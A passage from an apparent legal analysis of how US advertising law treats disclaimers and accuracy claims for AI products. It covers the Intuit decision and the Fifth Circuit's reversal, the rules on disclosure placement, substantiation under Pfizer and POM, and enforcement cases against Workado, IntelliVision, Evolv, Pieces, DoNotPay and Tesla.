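Intuit tested four of its advertisements in 2020. Among people who saw only the brand name, 33% agreed that TurboTax would let them file for free. Agreement was 45%, 45% and 57% for the three advertisements without small print, and 48% for the one with it. Bedoya inferred that the small print had made no difference. That is probably right, but the advertisements also had different storylines. Isolating the effect of the small print would have required showing the same advertisement with and without it.

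AI companies are likely to reuse several of Intuit's replies, including its argument that consumers are sceptical and know that free offers have limits. When the FTC first sought an injunction in federal court, the judge remarked from the bench that "nobody thinks it is free to everybody". Bedoya answered that people may realise that some taxpayers don't qualify without realising that they themselves don't. Similarly, a person can know that chatbots get things wrong and still have no reason to doubt a particular answer.

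Intuit also hired an expert who compared its disclaimers with those of 18 other companies and judged Intuit's as good or better. Bedoya dismissed the comparison as irrelevant because it didn't show what viewers understood. He added that a disclaimer has to match the strength of the claim it qualifies, so Intuit's stronger message might have required stronger disclaimers than the other companies used. By that reasoning, a chatbot company gains little by showing that every competitor prints the same line under its chat box, and a company that advertises its answers as unusually trustworthy needs a stronger warning than one that doesn't.

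Lastly, Intuit argued that customers had to visit its website to use the product and could read the conditions there. Bedoya replied that the first contact had already been deceptive, and he rejected Intuit's view that the FTC's rule on first contacts applies only to physical shops. The website also did a poor job of correcting the deception, because its home page repeated the "free" claims in large type and put the conditions behind a small link. Many people were partway through their return before they discovered that they had to pay.

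### What the Fifth Circuit did with the case

Intuit appealed, and on 20 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, threw out the FTC's order. Judge Edith Jones (2026), in *Intuit, Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission*, held that the FTC had used the wrong forum and did not decide whether the advertisements misled anyone.

Jones's argument starts from *SEC v. Jarkesy*, a 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court held that the agency that polices securities markets could not impose fines for fraud through its own in-house judges. Fraud is an old kind of lawsuit, which the Constitution reserves for the federal courts. Jones reasoned that deceptive advertising, like fraud and deceit, centers on a false statement about something that matters. The FTC pointed out that, unlike someone suing for fraud, it doesn't have to prove intent or harm. Jones thought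 this made the FTC's claim easier to win but did not make it a new kind of claim. The FTC must therefore bring deceptive-advertising cases before a federal judge.

The court limited its ruling to deceptive advertising. Intuit had asked it to dismiss the case, but the court sent the case back to the FTC. In June 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that it would not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision. The department called the ruling narrow and noted that the FTC could still sue in federal court.

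The practical effects are wider because the FTC Act lets a company appeal an order in any circuit where it does business. That is how Intuit, a California company, could appeal to the Fifth Circuit, and any AI company with customers in Texas could do the same.

The ruling also affects the FTC's ability to recover money, and the law firm Cooley expected the consequences to be important (*Fifth Circuit Holds FTC Adjudication of Deceptive Advertising Claims Is Unconstitutional*, 2026). The FTC generally needs an order of its own before it can recover money for a first offence, so a company that gets the order set aside also removes the basis for recovery. State attorneys general don't face this limit. Intuit had already settled with all fifty states and the District of Columbia in 2022 for $141 million.

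A less obvious effect is a change in who judges the net impression. In Kraft, the appeals judges deferred to the commissioners' reading of the cheese advertisements. In a federal trial, the FTC is one of the parties, and a judge or jury decides what the advertisement conveyed. Jones noted that the agency might also have to meet a higher standard of proof. As a result, the FTC will probably rely more on consumer surveys, as Kraft wanted in 1992.

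Bedoya's opinion now has little legal force, since the order it supported no longer exists. But the rule he applied came from Removatron and other appeals-court decisions, and the Fifth Circuit left those alone.

### Front labels, back labels and private suits

Private lawsuits under state deception statutes have produced a parallel body of decisions about packaging. The question is usually whether a company can rely on the back of the package to correct a misleading message on the front. Three Ninth Circuit cases under California law show how the answer has developed.

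In *Williams v. Gerber* (2008), parents sued over Gerber's "Fruit Juice Snacks" for toddlers. The package showed oranges, peaches, strawberries and cherries, but the only juice inside was white grape juice from concentrate, and the main ingredients were corn syrup and sugar. The trial judge dismissed the suit because the ingredient list on the side was accurate, but the Ninth Circuit reversed the dismissal. The judges wrote that shoppers expect an ingredient list to confirm the front of the box, and shouldn't have to read it to find out that the front is wrong.

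In *McGinity v. Procter & Gamble* (2023), the front of a Pantene shampoo bottle showed the words "Nature Fusion" and an avocado on a leaf. Sean McGinity thought this meant that the shampoo was all or mostly natural, which it wasn't. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of his case. The court said "Nature Fusion" could mean a mixture of natural and synthetic ingredients, a mixture of several natural ones, or nothing in particular. A shopper who cared would have to read the back label, which listed synthetic ingredients alongside the avocado oil. The judges gave little weight to a survey McGinity had commissioned, partly because respondents had not seen the back label.

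In *Whiteside v. Kimberly-Clark* (2024), Summer Whiteside complained that Huggies baby wipes contained synthetic ingredients although their packages said "plant-based" and were decorated with leaves. The Ninth Circuit let her sue over the packages that said "plant-based" without qualification, even though the back disclosed the synthetic ingredients. It upheld the dismissal of her claims about packages where an asterisk after "plant-based" led to the words "70%+ by weight" on the front.

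The shampoo and unqualified wipes cases had different outcomes because the front of the wipes gave shoppers more information. "Plant-based wipes" describes what the wipes are made of, and a shopper can reasonably believe it and buy the packet. "Nature Fusion" does not state anything definite, so a shopper needs more information before forming any belief about the ingredients. The judges in Whiteside said that a label isn't ambiguous just because it has two possible meanings. Otherwise companies could escape almost any suit by thinking of an innocent reading.

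The decisions on Gerber's snacks and the unqualified wipes only allowed the suits to continue, without any finding that the packaging had misled shoppers.

This approach is more favorable to companies than the FTC's. If a significant minority of reasonable shoppers took "Nature Fusion" to mean natural, the FTC could hold the company liable for that meaning, even if other meanings were available. The agencies are also stricter about asterisks. In the 2000 telephone guidance, they wrote that an asterisk is generally not enough to send readers to important price information elsewhere in an advertisement. The Ninth Circuit thought an asterisk on a packet of wipes was enough to alert shoppers to a caveat. Shoppers may find it easier to check a packet in their hands than a full page of newsprint, but the two positions are hard to reconcile completely.

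The label cases may also be less useful to online sellers than they seem. Bedoya pointed out that shoppers in these disputes could check the back label when they first encountered the product. Someone watching a television advertisement has no back label to check. He also quoted *Bell v. Publix*, in which the Seventh Circuit cautioned that what matters is how consumers actually behave, and that grocery shoppers often decide quickly.

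A private suit over the symptom app's slogan alone would resemble the shampoo case. "Answers you can trust" is vague, so a judge might read it together with the warning line and dismiss the claim. A suit that included the film, which is more definite, would be more like the case over the wipes with the unqualified label.

### Noticing and understanding: the four Ps

If a disclaimer is clarifying, the next step is to check whether consumers will take it in. The FTC's standard is *clear and conspicuous*, which means that consumers notice the disclaimer, read it and understand it. In a September 2014 post, FTC staff explained the standard in terms of prominence, presentation, placement and proximity. They had recently written to more than 60 companies, including 20 of the 100 biggest advertisers in the country, about inadequate fine print.

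*Prominence* is whether people can easily read the disclaimer. It depends on the disclaimer's size and contrast, how long it stays on screen and what competes with it for attention. The staff gave white text on a pale or patterned background as an example of hard-to-read text.

*Presentation* is whether the wording is easy to understand. Legal and technical language fails this test, and so does plain language in the middle of a dense block of text. Short, familiar words can also fail if the company gives them its own meaning, as Intuit did with "simple returns."

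*Placement* is whether the disclaimer is where people look. One advertiser ran its disclaimer up the side of a print advertisement, at right angles to the main text. The staff observed that most people don't look at the bottom of a page or screen either, which is where nearly every chatbot displays its warning.

*Proximity* is whether the disclaimer is close to the claim it qualifies. The staff's maxim was "What the headline giveth, the footnote cannot taketh away."

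The post also explains why the FTC won't specify a font size. The standard is about results, so a company may use any design that leaves people with an accurate understanding. Advertisers complain that this leaves them guessing. The staff replied that advertisers make their living by getting people to notice things, and suggested that a company imagine how it would present the information if it actually wanted customers to have it.

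The FTC is more specific when it writes a definition into an order. Its order in *In the Matter of Intuit Inc*, which the Fifth Circuit threw out, required that any disclosure online or in software be "unavoidable" and that nothing else in the communication contradict it. It also provided that a disclosure behind a link or in a pop-up does not count as close to the claim. Intuit would have had to replace the word "simple" with the percentage of taxpayers who qualified, or a statement that most did not.

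Sometimes no label can correct the impression a message's overall design creates. The FTC noted in 1967 that an advertisement could imitate a news article so exactly that the caption "ADVERTISEMENT" above it would be meaningless.

### Screens, links and scrolling

The FTC's main guidance for digital products is *.com Disclosures*, a staff guide from 2000 that the agency rewrote in March 2013, when people were moving to smartphones. It applies the same principles to problems that don't arise in print.

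The guide recommends designs in which nobody has to scroll to find a disclaimer, because a user may never reach the bottom of a page. If scrolling is unavoidable, the company should give a specific cue that there is important information below, rather than rely on a scroll bar.

A company can put some details behind a link, but it should not do so with information integral to the claim, such as the cost or an important health warning. The link's label must make clear why people should click, so "details" and "terms and conditions" are poor choices. The guide also advises companies to check how many people follow the link, and to change it if few do.

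A disclaimer has to work on whatever device the consumer is using. A line that is legible beside a claim on a laptop may end up several screens away from it on a phone. If a format leaves no room for a disclaimer that the claim needs, the company shouldn't make the claim in that format. The guide also warns companies not to put necessary disclaimers only in their terms of use.

In June 2022, FTC staff asked the public how to update the guide, saying that some companies were wrongly citing it to justify deceptive designs. The commissioners still quoted the 2013 edition in the Intuit decision in January 2024, and no replacement had appeared by mid-2025. The guide therefore predates modern chatbots, and the FTC has addressed disclosures for AI products separately, in its 2026 proposal on AI accuracy.

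### Four places for the symptom app's warning

Assume again that the film has convinced users that the app is about as good as a doctor. The company can put its warning in the terms of service, on a sign-up screen, under the chat box or in the answers themselves.

A disclaimer is weakest in the terms of service, where it is far from every claim it is supposed to qualify. Telling people not to rely on the app also contradicts "Answers you can trust", so moving the sentence to the top of the app store page in large type would only make the contradiction easier to see. The terms may still help the company in a contract dispute over what it owes a user, but they do very little to change the net impression.

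A sign-up screen is much better at getting attention. The company can fill the screen with one plain sentence and make users respond before they continue, much as the contestants in the FTC's old case had to read the rules to enter. "This app misses many rare illnesses" would tell people something new that they could act on. But the screen appears once, and a user may ask about a worrying symptom eight months later. It also comes too late to make up for the film, which by then has already brought the user to the app.

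The line under the chat box is always there when the user types, but it is small, grey and at the bottom of the screen. Even if the company made it large and black, users could read that the app can make mistakes and still believe that it is as good as a doctor, since doctors make mistakes too. The line doesn't correct that belief because, like the sentence that ECM offered to add, it is true but leaves out the one fact that consumers have wrong. Experiments can test whether people read such lines at all.

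The company can put a specific disclaimer inside the answer. The app could add, below the name of a common illness and in the same type: "These symptoms also fit two rare conditions that this app often misses. A blood test can tell them apart." This disclaimer is next to the claim it qualifies, and it changes what the user believes about that answer. If the app reads its answers aloud, it should read the disclaimer aloud too, since the Intuit order would have required a disclosure to come by the same means as the message.

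This placement is difficult because the app can't detect when a user has a rare illness, so the company has to work out which patterns of symptoms should trigger the note. If the company attaches the note to every answer to be safe, the note becomes another general warning. The app could also undermine the note by opening with "You have a sinus infection" and adding the doubt afterwards, which would repeat the contradiction in the phone advertisements.

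A warning inside the app can't correct the film for people who have seen only the film. The company would have to state the limitation in the film itself, in both speech and text, and make it about as noticeable as the matching diagnosis. When a disclaimer is this hard to write, FTC staff advise advertisers to reconsider the claim. A claim such as "Quick answers about common illnesses" would need a much shorter disclaimer.

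## Accuracy figures, capability claims and the proof behind them

If the symptom app's company replaced "Answers you can trust" with "98% accurate", it could no longer call the headline puffery. A percentage is an objective claim, and the FTC expects a company to have evidence for an objective claim before making it. Lawyers call that evidence *substantiation*, and the FTC relies heavily on this requirement in its cases about AI accuracy figures.

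### The promise of proof behind a claim

The requirement dates from a 1972 FTC decision about Pfizer's advertising for a sunburn treatment. According to BBB National Programs' *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s* (2021), the commissioners held that consumers are entitled to rely on a manufacturer to have a "reasonable basis" for its performance claims, and should not have to enter into an "economic gamble" to find out whether a product works. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review article on the decision, highlights the FTC's harsher warning that a claim made without prior evidence would break Section 5 even if it was true.

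The FTC can punish a company for a true claim if the company was guessing, because the company has still misled people about its evidence. In its policy statement on substantiation, the FTC (1984) explained that consumers assume a company has some basis for an objective claim and would rely on the claim less if they knew the company was guessing.

The amount of evidence depends first on what the advertisement conveys. A company that advertises "tests prove" must have the tests. If the advertisement only implies a certain kind of support, the company needs that kind of support too. Where the advertisement gives no hint, the FTC weighs what are now called the Pfizer factors:

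- the type of claim and the type of product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of developing the evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field think reasonable

For a health chatbot, most of these factors favor requiring strong evidence. A wrong diagnosis can do serious harm, and testing software costs much less than testing a drug, since a company can run thousands of past cases through a chatbot without putting a patient at risk. The benefits of a true claim favor requiring less, because if the FTC asked for too much evidence, a company with a good product might be unable to advertise how well it works.

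Evidence that a company gathers after making a claim has limited value. The FTC may consider it when deciding whether to bring a case, how good the earlier evidence was, or how broad an order should be. But a company can't fill a gap in its earlier evidence by running the missing tests later.

The 1984 statement also extends the duty to implied claims. The commissioners accepted that a company is unlikely to have evidence for a claim it doesn't think it is making, but they expect companies to anticipate reasonable interpretations and have evidence for them. A company therefore has to be able to prove the net impression it creates as well as its literal claims.

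### How much proof the FTC can demand

POM Wonderful sells pomegranate juice and supplements. From 2003 to 2010 it ran advertisements citing medical studies on heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. The company, its owners and an affiliated company had together spent more than $35 million on over a hundred studies. The FTC still found many of the advertisements deceptive, and the D.C. Circuit upheld most of that decision in *POM Wonderful, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015).

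The judges distinguished two types of claim. An *efficacy claim* conveys that a product works, and the company needs a reasonable basis for it under the Pfizer factors. An *establishment claim* conveys that science has shown the product to work. If the company names a specific kind of proof, it must have exactly that proof. If it uses a vaguer phrase, such as "medically proven", it must have enough evidence to satisfy scientists in the field. An AI company that advertises "identifies common illnesses" is making an efficacy claim, and one that advertises "clinically validated" is probably making an establishment claim, which requires stronger evidence.

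POM relied on weak studies and chose selectively among them. It kept promoting a study in which ten patients drank the juice, without mentioning that larger, later studies had found otherwise. Its evidence on erectile dysfunction came from a single unvalidated question, while the validated questionnaire in the same study showed no improvement. All the men in its prostate study had received treatments that could explain the good results by themselves. AI companies are also tempted to report results selectively, because dozens of benchmarks exist and a model nearly always does well on some of them.

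The company had described some results as "promising", "initial" or "preliminary". The FTC thought these words put a positive spin on the studies and did not change the net impression, though it accepted that a plain statement that the evidence was inconclusive might have changed it. By that reasoning, an AI company gets little protection from calling its accuracy tests "early" if it reports their results in glowing terms.

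The FTC relied on medical experts who testified that claims to treat or prevent a disease need a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people by chance to the product or a comparison group. The D.C. Circuit agreed and let the FTC require at least one such trial before POM made any disease claim. But the FTC's order had demanded two trials for every disease, and the judges struck that part down under the First Amendment's protection for commercial speech. They reasoned that a second trial adds certainty, but so would a third. A fixed rule of two would have stopped a company with one excellent trial and a mass of supporting research from making its claim, and consumers would have lost useful information. The FTC's experts had asked for two trials only for the heart disease claims.

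The FTC can therefore demand the kind of evidence that experts in a field require, but it has to justify any fixed amount. This standard is harder to apply to chatbots than to health claims about juice, because medicine has an agreed method for showing that a treatment works, while AI researchers still argue about how to measure a model's reliability. The D.C. Circuit also deferred to the FTC's findings about what experts required, and the agency loses that deference wherever the Fifth Circuit's Intuit ruling applies.

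### Workado and a score from the wrong test

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text at $49 a month. It advertised that the tool could tell "with 98.3% accuracy" whether a person or an AI had written something.

In its complaint in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the FTC alleged that Workado had neither built nor tested the model behind its AI-detection tool. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado sold it mainly for use on marketing copy and other everyday writing, and claimed that it also worked on text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4. It told customers that the training material included blog posts and Wikipedia.

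The 98.3% figure was a real test result, but the test used academic text. The students had also published results for non-academic text, where the model's best overall accuracy was 74.5% and it correctly identified AI-written text only 53.2% of the time.

The detector's *accuracy*, 74.5%, is the share of all texts, human and AI, that it classifies correctly. Its *hit rate*, 53.2%, is the share of AI-written texts that it catches. The FTC blurred the two in its April 2025 press release, which gave 53% as the tool's "accuracy rate". If both figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the detector would have been right about roughly 96% of the human texts, because the average of 53.2 and 95.8 is 74.5. It would have missed nearly half of the AI texts but seldom flagged a human one. The FTC compared the tool to a coin toss only for customers checking whether their own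 AI-written copy would be caught. A student worried about a false accusation would need the figure for human texts.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC made the order final in August 2025. Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" that is sufficient in quality, quantity and timeliness. It must keep its test data and record how it separated that data from the training data and why the data suits customers' likely use of the product. It also had to email its subscribers that the FTC said Workado lacked proof of the 98% figure.

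Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing as well. The agency declined, saying that the duty to hold evidence was enough. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) had described a requirement for Workado to post a statement of its evidence online within a day of making a claim, but the final order does not include it. Customers will therefore still have to take any new figure on trust, although the FTC can demand to see the evidence for it.

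### How a true 98% can mislead

Workado's accuracy figure was allegedly wrong for the text its customers submitted. Even a figure that is right for customers' own material can leave a false impression.

A detector that catches 98% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of student-written ones can still be wrong about nearly half the essays it flags. If a college runs 10,000 essays through it and 500 are AI-written, the detector flags 490 of those 500. It also flags 5% of the 9,500 student-written essays, which is 475. Of the 965 flagged essays, only 490, or about 51%, are AI-written.

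In general, the share of alarms that are right is

(hit rate × share of positives) ÷ (hit rate × share of positives + false-alarm rate × share of negatives).

For the college, that is 0.049 ÷ (0.049 + 0.0475), or about 0.51. The detector has not changed, but the answer depends heavily on how common AI-written essays are:

| Share of essays that are AI-written | Alarms per 10,000 essays | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
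|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,150 | 4,900 | 95% |
| 20% | 2,360 | 1,960 | 83% |
| 5% | 965 | 490 | 51% |
| 1% | 593 | 98 | 17% |

An overall accuracy figure would hide the problem just as well. The detector classifies 95.15% of the college's essays correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would classify 95% correctly, because 95% of the essays are honest.

Suppose the company truthfully advertises "Catches 98% of AI-written essays". A lecturer who reads this and then sees a student's essay flagged may well conclude that the student almost certainly cheated, when the odds are about even. Whether the law treats that conclusion as an implied claim depends on how many reasonable lecturers would draw it, which a copy test could measure. If enough of them would, the company needs evidence that flagged essays are nearly always AI-written, and that evidence can't exist for this college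 because only about half of them are.

Printing the false-alarm rate beside the hit rate would help, but readers would still have to work out for themselves what share of alarms are wrong. A sentence such as "If one essay in twenty is AI-written, about half of our alarms will be wrong" would do more to correct the impression.

### IntelliVision and the several meanings of "zero bias"

IntelliVision makes facial recognition software, which its parent company has built into home security products. It advertised that the software had "zero gender or racial bias", that it had trained the software on millions of faces, and that a photo or video could not fool it. It told trade customers that the software's accuracy was among the highest on the market.

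IntelliVision had submitted its algorithms to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that runs public tests of facial recognition. In *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the FTC used the results to allege that error rates differed by sex and region of birth. In December 2023 the algorithms ranked outside the top 100 on one of NIST's main measures, how often the software fails to match two images of the same person. The FTC also alleged that the company had not used the millions of faces it claimed, but images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. It further alleged that IntelliVision had no tests to support its bias claims and too few to support its claim about photos and videos.

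The claim of "zero bias" has no single meaning. Ferguson (2024) voted for the complaint but declined to define bias in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. He wrote that it could mean equal error rates across groups, but could also refer to the developers' intentions or to how carefully they trained the system. Because IntelliVision had not specified a meaning, it had to be able to prove every reasonable interpretation, including equal error rates, which its software did not have.

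The same reasoning applies to "98% accurate". Readers could take it to mean the share of all cases the product gets right, the share of AI-written texts it catches, or the chance that a particular alarm is correct. If Ferguson is right, a company that leaves the phrase undefined must have evidence for each of these meanings that a reasonable consumer might adopt. He was writing only for himself, in a settled case, but he based the argument on the FTC's policy statements and was chairman by the time the agency issued its Workado complaint.

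The FTC's proposed order bars IntelliVision from making claims about accuracy, bias or spoofing without competent and reliable testing. The company must document the number and source of the test images, the number of different people in them, any demographic information it collected and how it altered the images. The last requirement addresses the alleged practice of altering images of 100,000 people to produce millions of faces. The FTC later voted 5–0 to finalize the order. IntelliVision neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

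### Evolv and the cost of catching more

Evolv sells walk-through scanners, called Evolv Express, to schools and stadiums. It advertised that they detected weapons while ignoring harmless items such as laptops and water bottles, and that they were more accurate than metal detectors. The FTC sued in November 2024, alleging that the claims were false and unsubstantiated.

Sports Litigation Alert's *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies* describes the incidents and tests behind the dispute. In a 2021 test at a soccer stadium in Columbus, Ohio, the scanners missed two small handguns and detected knives 58% of the time. In October 2022 a scanner at a school missed a seven-inch knife that was later used in a stabbing. The school made the scanner more sensitive, and the false-alarm rate rose to 50%.

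A detector's maker can usually raise the hit rate by accepting more false alarms, so neither figure means much without the other. A "50% false-alarm rate" presumably means that about half the people carrying nothing dangerous set off the alarm. In a school where one student in a thousand has a knife, that would produce roughly 500 alarms for every knife. The phrase could also mean that half the alarms were false, but then the other half would have found weapons, which is hard to believe of a school.

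The FTC also objected to Evolv calling Express a "weapons detection" system and not a metal detector. In a passage quoted by EFF, a digital-rights group, the FTC alleged that this was "solely a marketing distinction", because the scanners detect only metal. Many weapons are metal, so the phrase is not simply false, but customers could easily take it to mean that the scanner can tell weapons from other metal objects.

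A federal magistrate judge entered the agreed order on 5 December 2024. The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) sets out its terms. Evolv must have competent and reliable evidence for claims about detection, false alarms, screening speed, labour costs and test results, including claims it makes through a product name or an illustration. It also had to let certain schools cancel their contracts within 60 days of a notice. The offer excluded schools that had run a pilot of at least 30 days, had bought 15 or more units or had added units more than 45 days after first using the system. The likely reason is that those schools had seen how the scanners performed before committing. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the order doesn't require it to pay anything.

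### Pieces and a very small error rate

State attorneys general can also act on accuracy figures, as Texas did in a case about hallucinations. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' conditions for hospital staff. Troutman Pepper (2024) reports that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001% and less than 1 per 100,000, which are the same number.

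The Texas Attorney General announced in September 2024 that his office's investigation had found that Pieces' metrics were likely inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. No court made a finding. Pieces denied any violation and told The HIPAA Journal that it strongly believed it had stated its hallucination rate accurately.

A rate that low is difficult to prove. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000 summaries, reviewers who checked 100,000 of them would have about a 37% chance of finding no severe hallucinations. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find none. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* notes that the company had announced more than 5.4 million summaries, so there were enough for such a check. At the advertised rate,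 fewer than 54 of them would contain severe hallucinations.

The meaning of an error rate also depends on who decides what counts as "severe", and on whether the rate is per summary, per sentence or per fact. A company with a narrow definition could truthfully report a tiny rate while doctors regularly found less severe mistakes. The Texas settlement addresses this by requiring Pieces to disclose clearly and conspicuously what its metrics mean or, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, have a third-party auditor substantiate them. The agreement lasts five years, and Pieces said that the state could rescind it after one. Unlike the Workado order, the agreement lets outsiders judge a figure for themselves if the definitions are clear.

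### Claims about what a product can do

Companies usually advertise AI products by promising that they can do a job, without citing percentages. Regulators then ask whether the product can do it and how the company knows.

In autumn 2024 the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, five actions over deceptive uses of AI or deceptive claims about it. One was against DoNotPay, which sold an online service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check its legal features. The company settled for $193,000, and the order became final in February 2025. DoNotPay may now claim that its service performs like a professional only if it has evidence for the claim.

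DoNotPay offered its "robot lawyer" as a substitute for a lawyer, which gives consumers a definite standard to hold it to, even though the phrase is partly a joke and a company might call it puffery. The symptom app's film sets a similar standard by showing the app's diagnosis matching the doctor's. If viewers conclude that the app is about as good as a doctor, the company needs a test that compares the app with doctors.

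accessiBe sold software that it claimed could make any website comply with the international guidelines on access for disabled people. The FTC alleged that the software failed on basic parts of a page, such as menus, headings and images. The company agreed to pay $1 million, and the order became final in April 2025. A promise about "any website" is easy to disprove, because one failure is enough. The FTC also alleged that accessiBe had presented paid articles and reviews as independent opinions, a charge that depends on format in the way the bookseller's torn magazine page did.

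Air AI marketed conversational software that it said could replace human customer service staff. The FTC sued in August 2025, mainly alleging that the company had misled small businesses about growth, earnings and refunds.

In August 2026, the FTC finalized the Active Listening orders against Cox Media Group and two smaller firms. The agency had alleged an outright falsehood, so it did not need to examine the overall impression.

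### What the Rytr reversal changed

The FTC also pursued Rytr in Operation AI Comply, but because customers could use its writing tool to produce detailed fake reviews, not because Rytr had exaggerated what the tool could do. Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, then the two Republican commissioners, voted against the case in 2024. Ferguson was chairman by the time the FTC set the order aside in December 2025. A few months earlier, the White House had told the agency in its AI Action Plan to review past orders that might burden AI innovation.

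The FTC is still policing AI claims. It finalised the Workado order four months before it dropped Rytr, and the Active Listening orders eight months after. The Republican commissioners had also joined unanimous votes against Evolv and IntelliVision. The current FTC seems to distinguish between companies that misdescribe their own AI products and companies whose products other people might misuse, and only the second group has gained from the reversal.

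### What each case turned on

The table sorts the cases by whether the dispute was about a false statement, missing proof, or literally true words that created a misleading overall impression. The entries describe allegations, except for the outcomes.

| Company | Claim | False statement or missing proof | Impression at odds with literally true words | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workado | 98% accurate at spotting AI text | Both | Partly: a real score from a different kind of text | FTC order, final August 2025 |
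| IntelliVision | Top accuracy, zero bias, millions of faces | Both | Partly: "bias" has several meanings | FTC order, later made final |
| Evolv | Detects weapons, ignores harmless items | Both | Partly: "weapons detection" for a scanner that detects metal | Agreed court order, December 2024 |
| Pieces | Under 1 severe hallucination per 100,000 | Figure "likely inaccurate" | Possibly, depending on the definition of "severe" | Texas settlement, September 2024 |
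| DoNotPay | Substitute for a lawyer | Mainly missing proof | Little | FTC order, final February 2025 |
| accessiBe | Makes any website accessible | Both | Yes, for the disguised reviews | FTC order, final April 2025 |
| Air AI | Business growth, earnings, refunds | Mainly false statements | Little | FTC lawsuit, August 2025 |
| Cox Media Group | Targets ads using overheard conversations | False statement | None | FTC orders, final August 2026 |
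| Rytr | None about its own reliability | Neither | None | FTC order, set aside December 2025 |

The fourth column has little in it. Workado comes closest to fitting there because 98.3% was a genuine result, but the company applied it to kinds of text on which the model had done much worse. That made the claim itself false, so the FTC didn't need to argue that true words had left a false impression. In the Evolv case, the argument about the "weapons detection" label came alongside allegations that the scanners missed weapons.

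The orders in the table all came from settlements, so no judge decided what those advertisements conveyed to a reasonable consumer. The cases also provide little evidence about warnings. The FTC's complaints against Workado and IntelliVision mention no disclaimer, so neither case tested whether a line like the one under the symptom app's text box can correct a strong claim. Disputes over product names and footnotes, and lawsuits against the makers of general chatbots, address that question more directly. A case against a company that advertised a true 98% hit rate to colleges where few essays are AI-written would be a cleaner test of overall impression than any of these nine.

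## Product names and footnotes: Tesla, Apple Intelligence and Microsoft Copilot

The FTC's AI cases were mostly about claims that the agency called false or unproven. Tesla and Apple, by contrast, had disclosed limits on what they were selling, and Microsoft had worded a statistic accurately. The question in each dispute, which the FTC cases barely addressed, was whether buyers would be misled anyway.

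### California's case against Tesla

Tesla's driver-assistance software steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from 0 to 5, and Tesla's software is Level 2. A Level 5 car can drive anywhere without human attention. Tesla called its basic package "Autopilot" and sold a more capable one as "Full Self-Driving Capability", or FSD.

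The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses car makers and dealers, so it can threaten a company's permission to sell cars. It began investigating Tesla's marketing in 2021. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla's website used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" from May 2021, next to a description of a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not do that. The Verge reported that the department considered the names to be claims about what the cars could do, as well as brand names.

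Tesla had also told buyers that the features needed active supervision and did not make the car autonomous. It relied on those statements, and on the word "Capability", when it asked an administrative law judge to dismiss the case in 2024. The judge refused, without deciding whether the marketing was misleading (Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV*, 2024). Tesla had also argued that the department had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and objected too late, and that the First Amendment protected them (Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations*, 2023).

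After a five-day hearing in July 2025, the judge ruled against Tesla on both names. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* reports that the judge called "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". "Autopilot" was not "unambiguously false", but the judge placed it in "a long but unlawful tradition" of companies that use ambiguity to mislead people while keeping some deniability. In the judge's view, a reasonable person could believe that a car on Autopilot doesn't need the driver's constant attention.

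Tesla argued that no reasonable person would take "Full Self-Driving" to mean that the car fully drives itself. This puffery defence is awkward because Tesla charged thousands of dollars for the feature. The judge thought a reasonable consumer probably would believe that such a car could travel safely without constant human attention, and wrote that "this belief is wrong", as quoted by the Daily Dot. The judge also considered surveys of people who had seen Tesla's marketing.

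The judge treated the sentence about trips with no action required similarly. Tesla described it as a statement of what it intended to build, but the judge pointed out that Tesla had written it in the present tense and that its marketing suggested only "legal reasons" prevented full autonomy.

Tesla lost on both names despite its statements that the driver must supervise. For "Full Self-Driving", we would expect this from the distinction between clarifying a claim and contradicting it. If the name means that the car drives itself, a notice that the driver must supervise contradicts it. "Autopilot" is a closer call because a notice could in principle settle which of two meanings Tesla intended. The ruling went against Tesla partly because the judge thought the company had wanted the name to carry both meanings.

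The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days but did not propose refunds, because the case had not established how much money buyers had lost. In December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but softened the penalty, permanently staying the manufacturing suspension and giving Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin. The deadline did not cover "Full Self-Driving", because Tesla had already changed that name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

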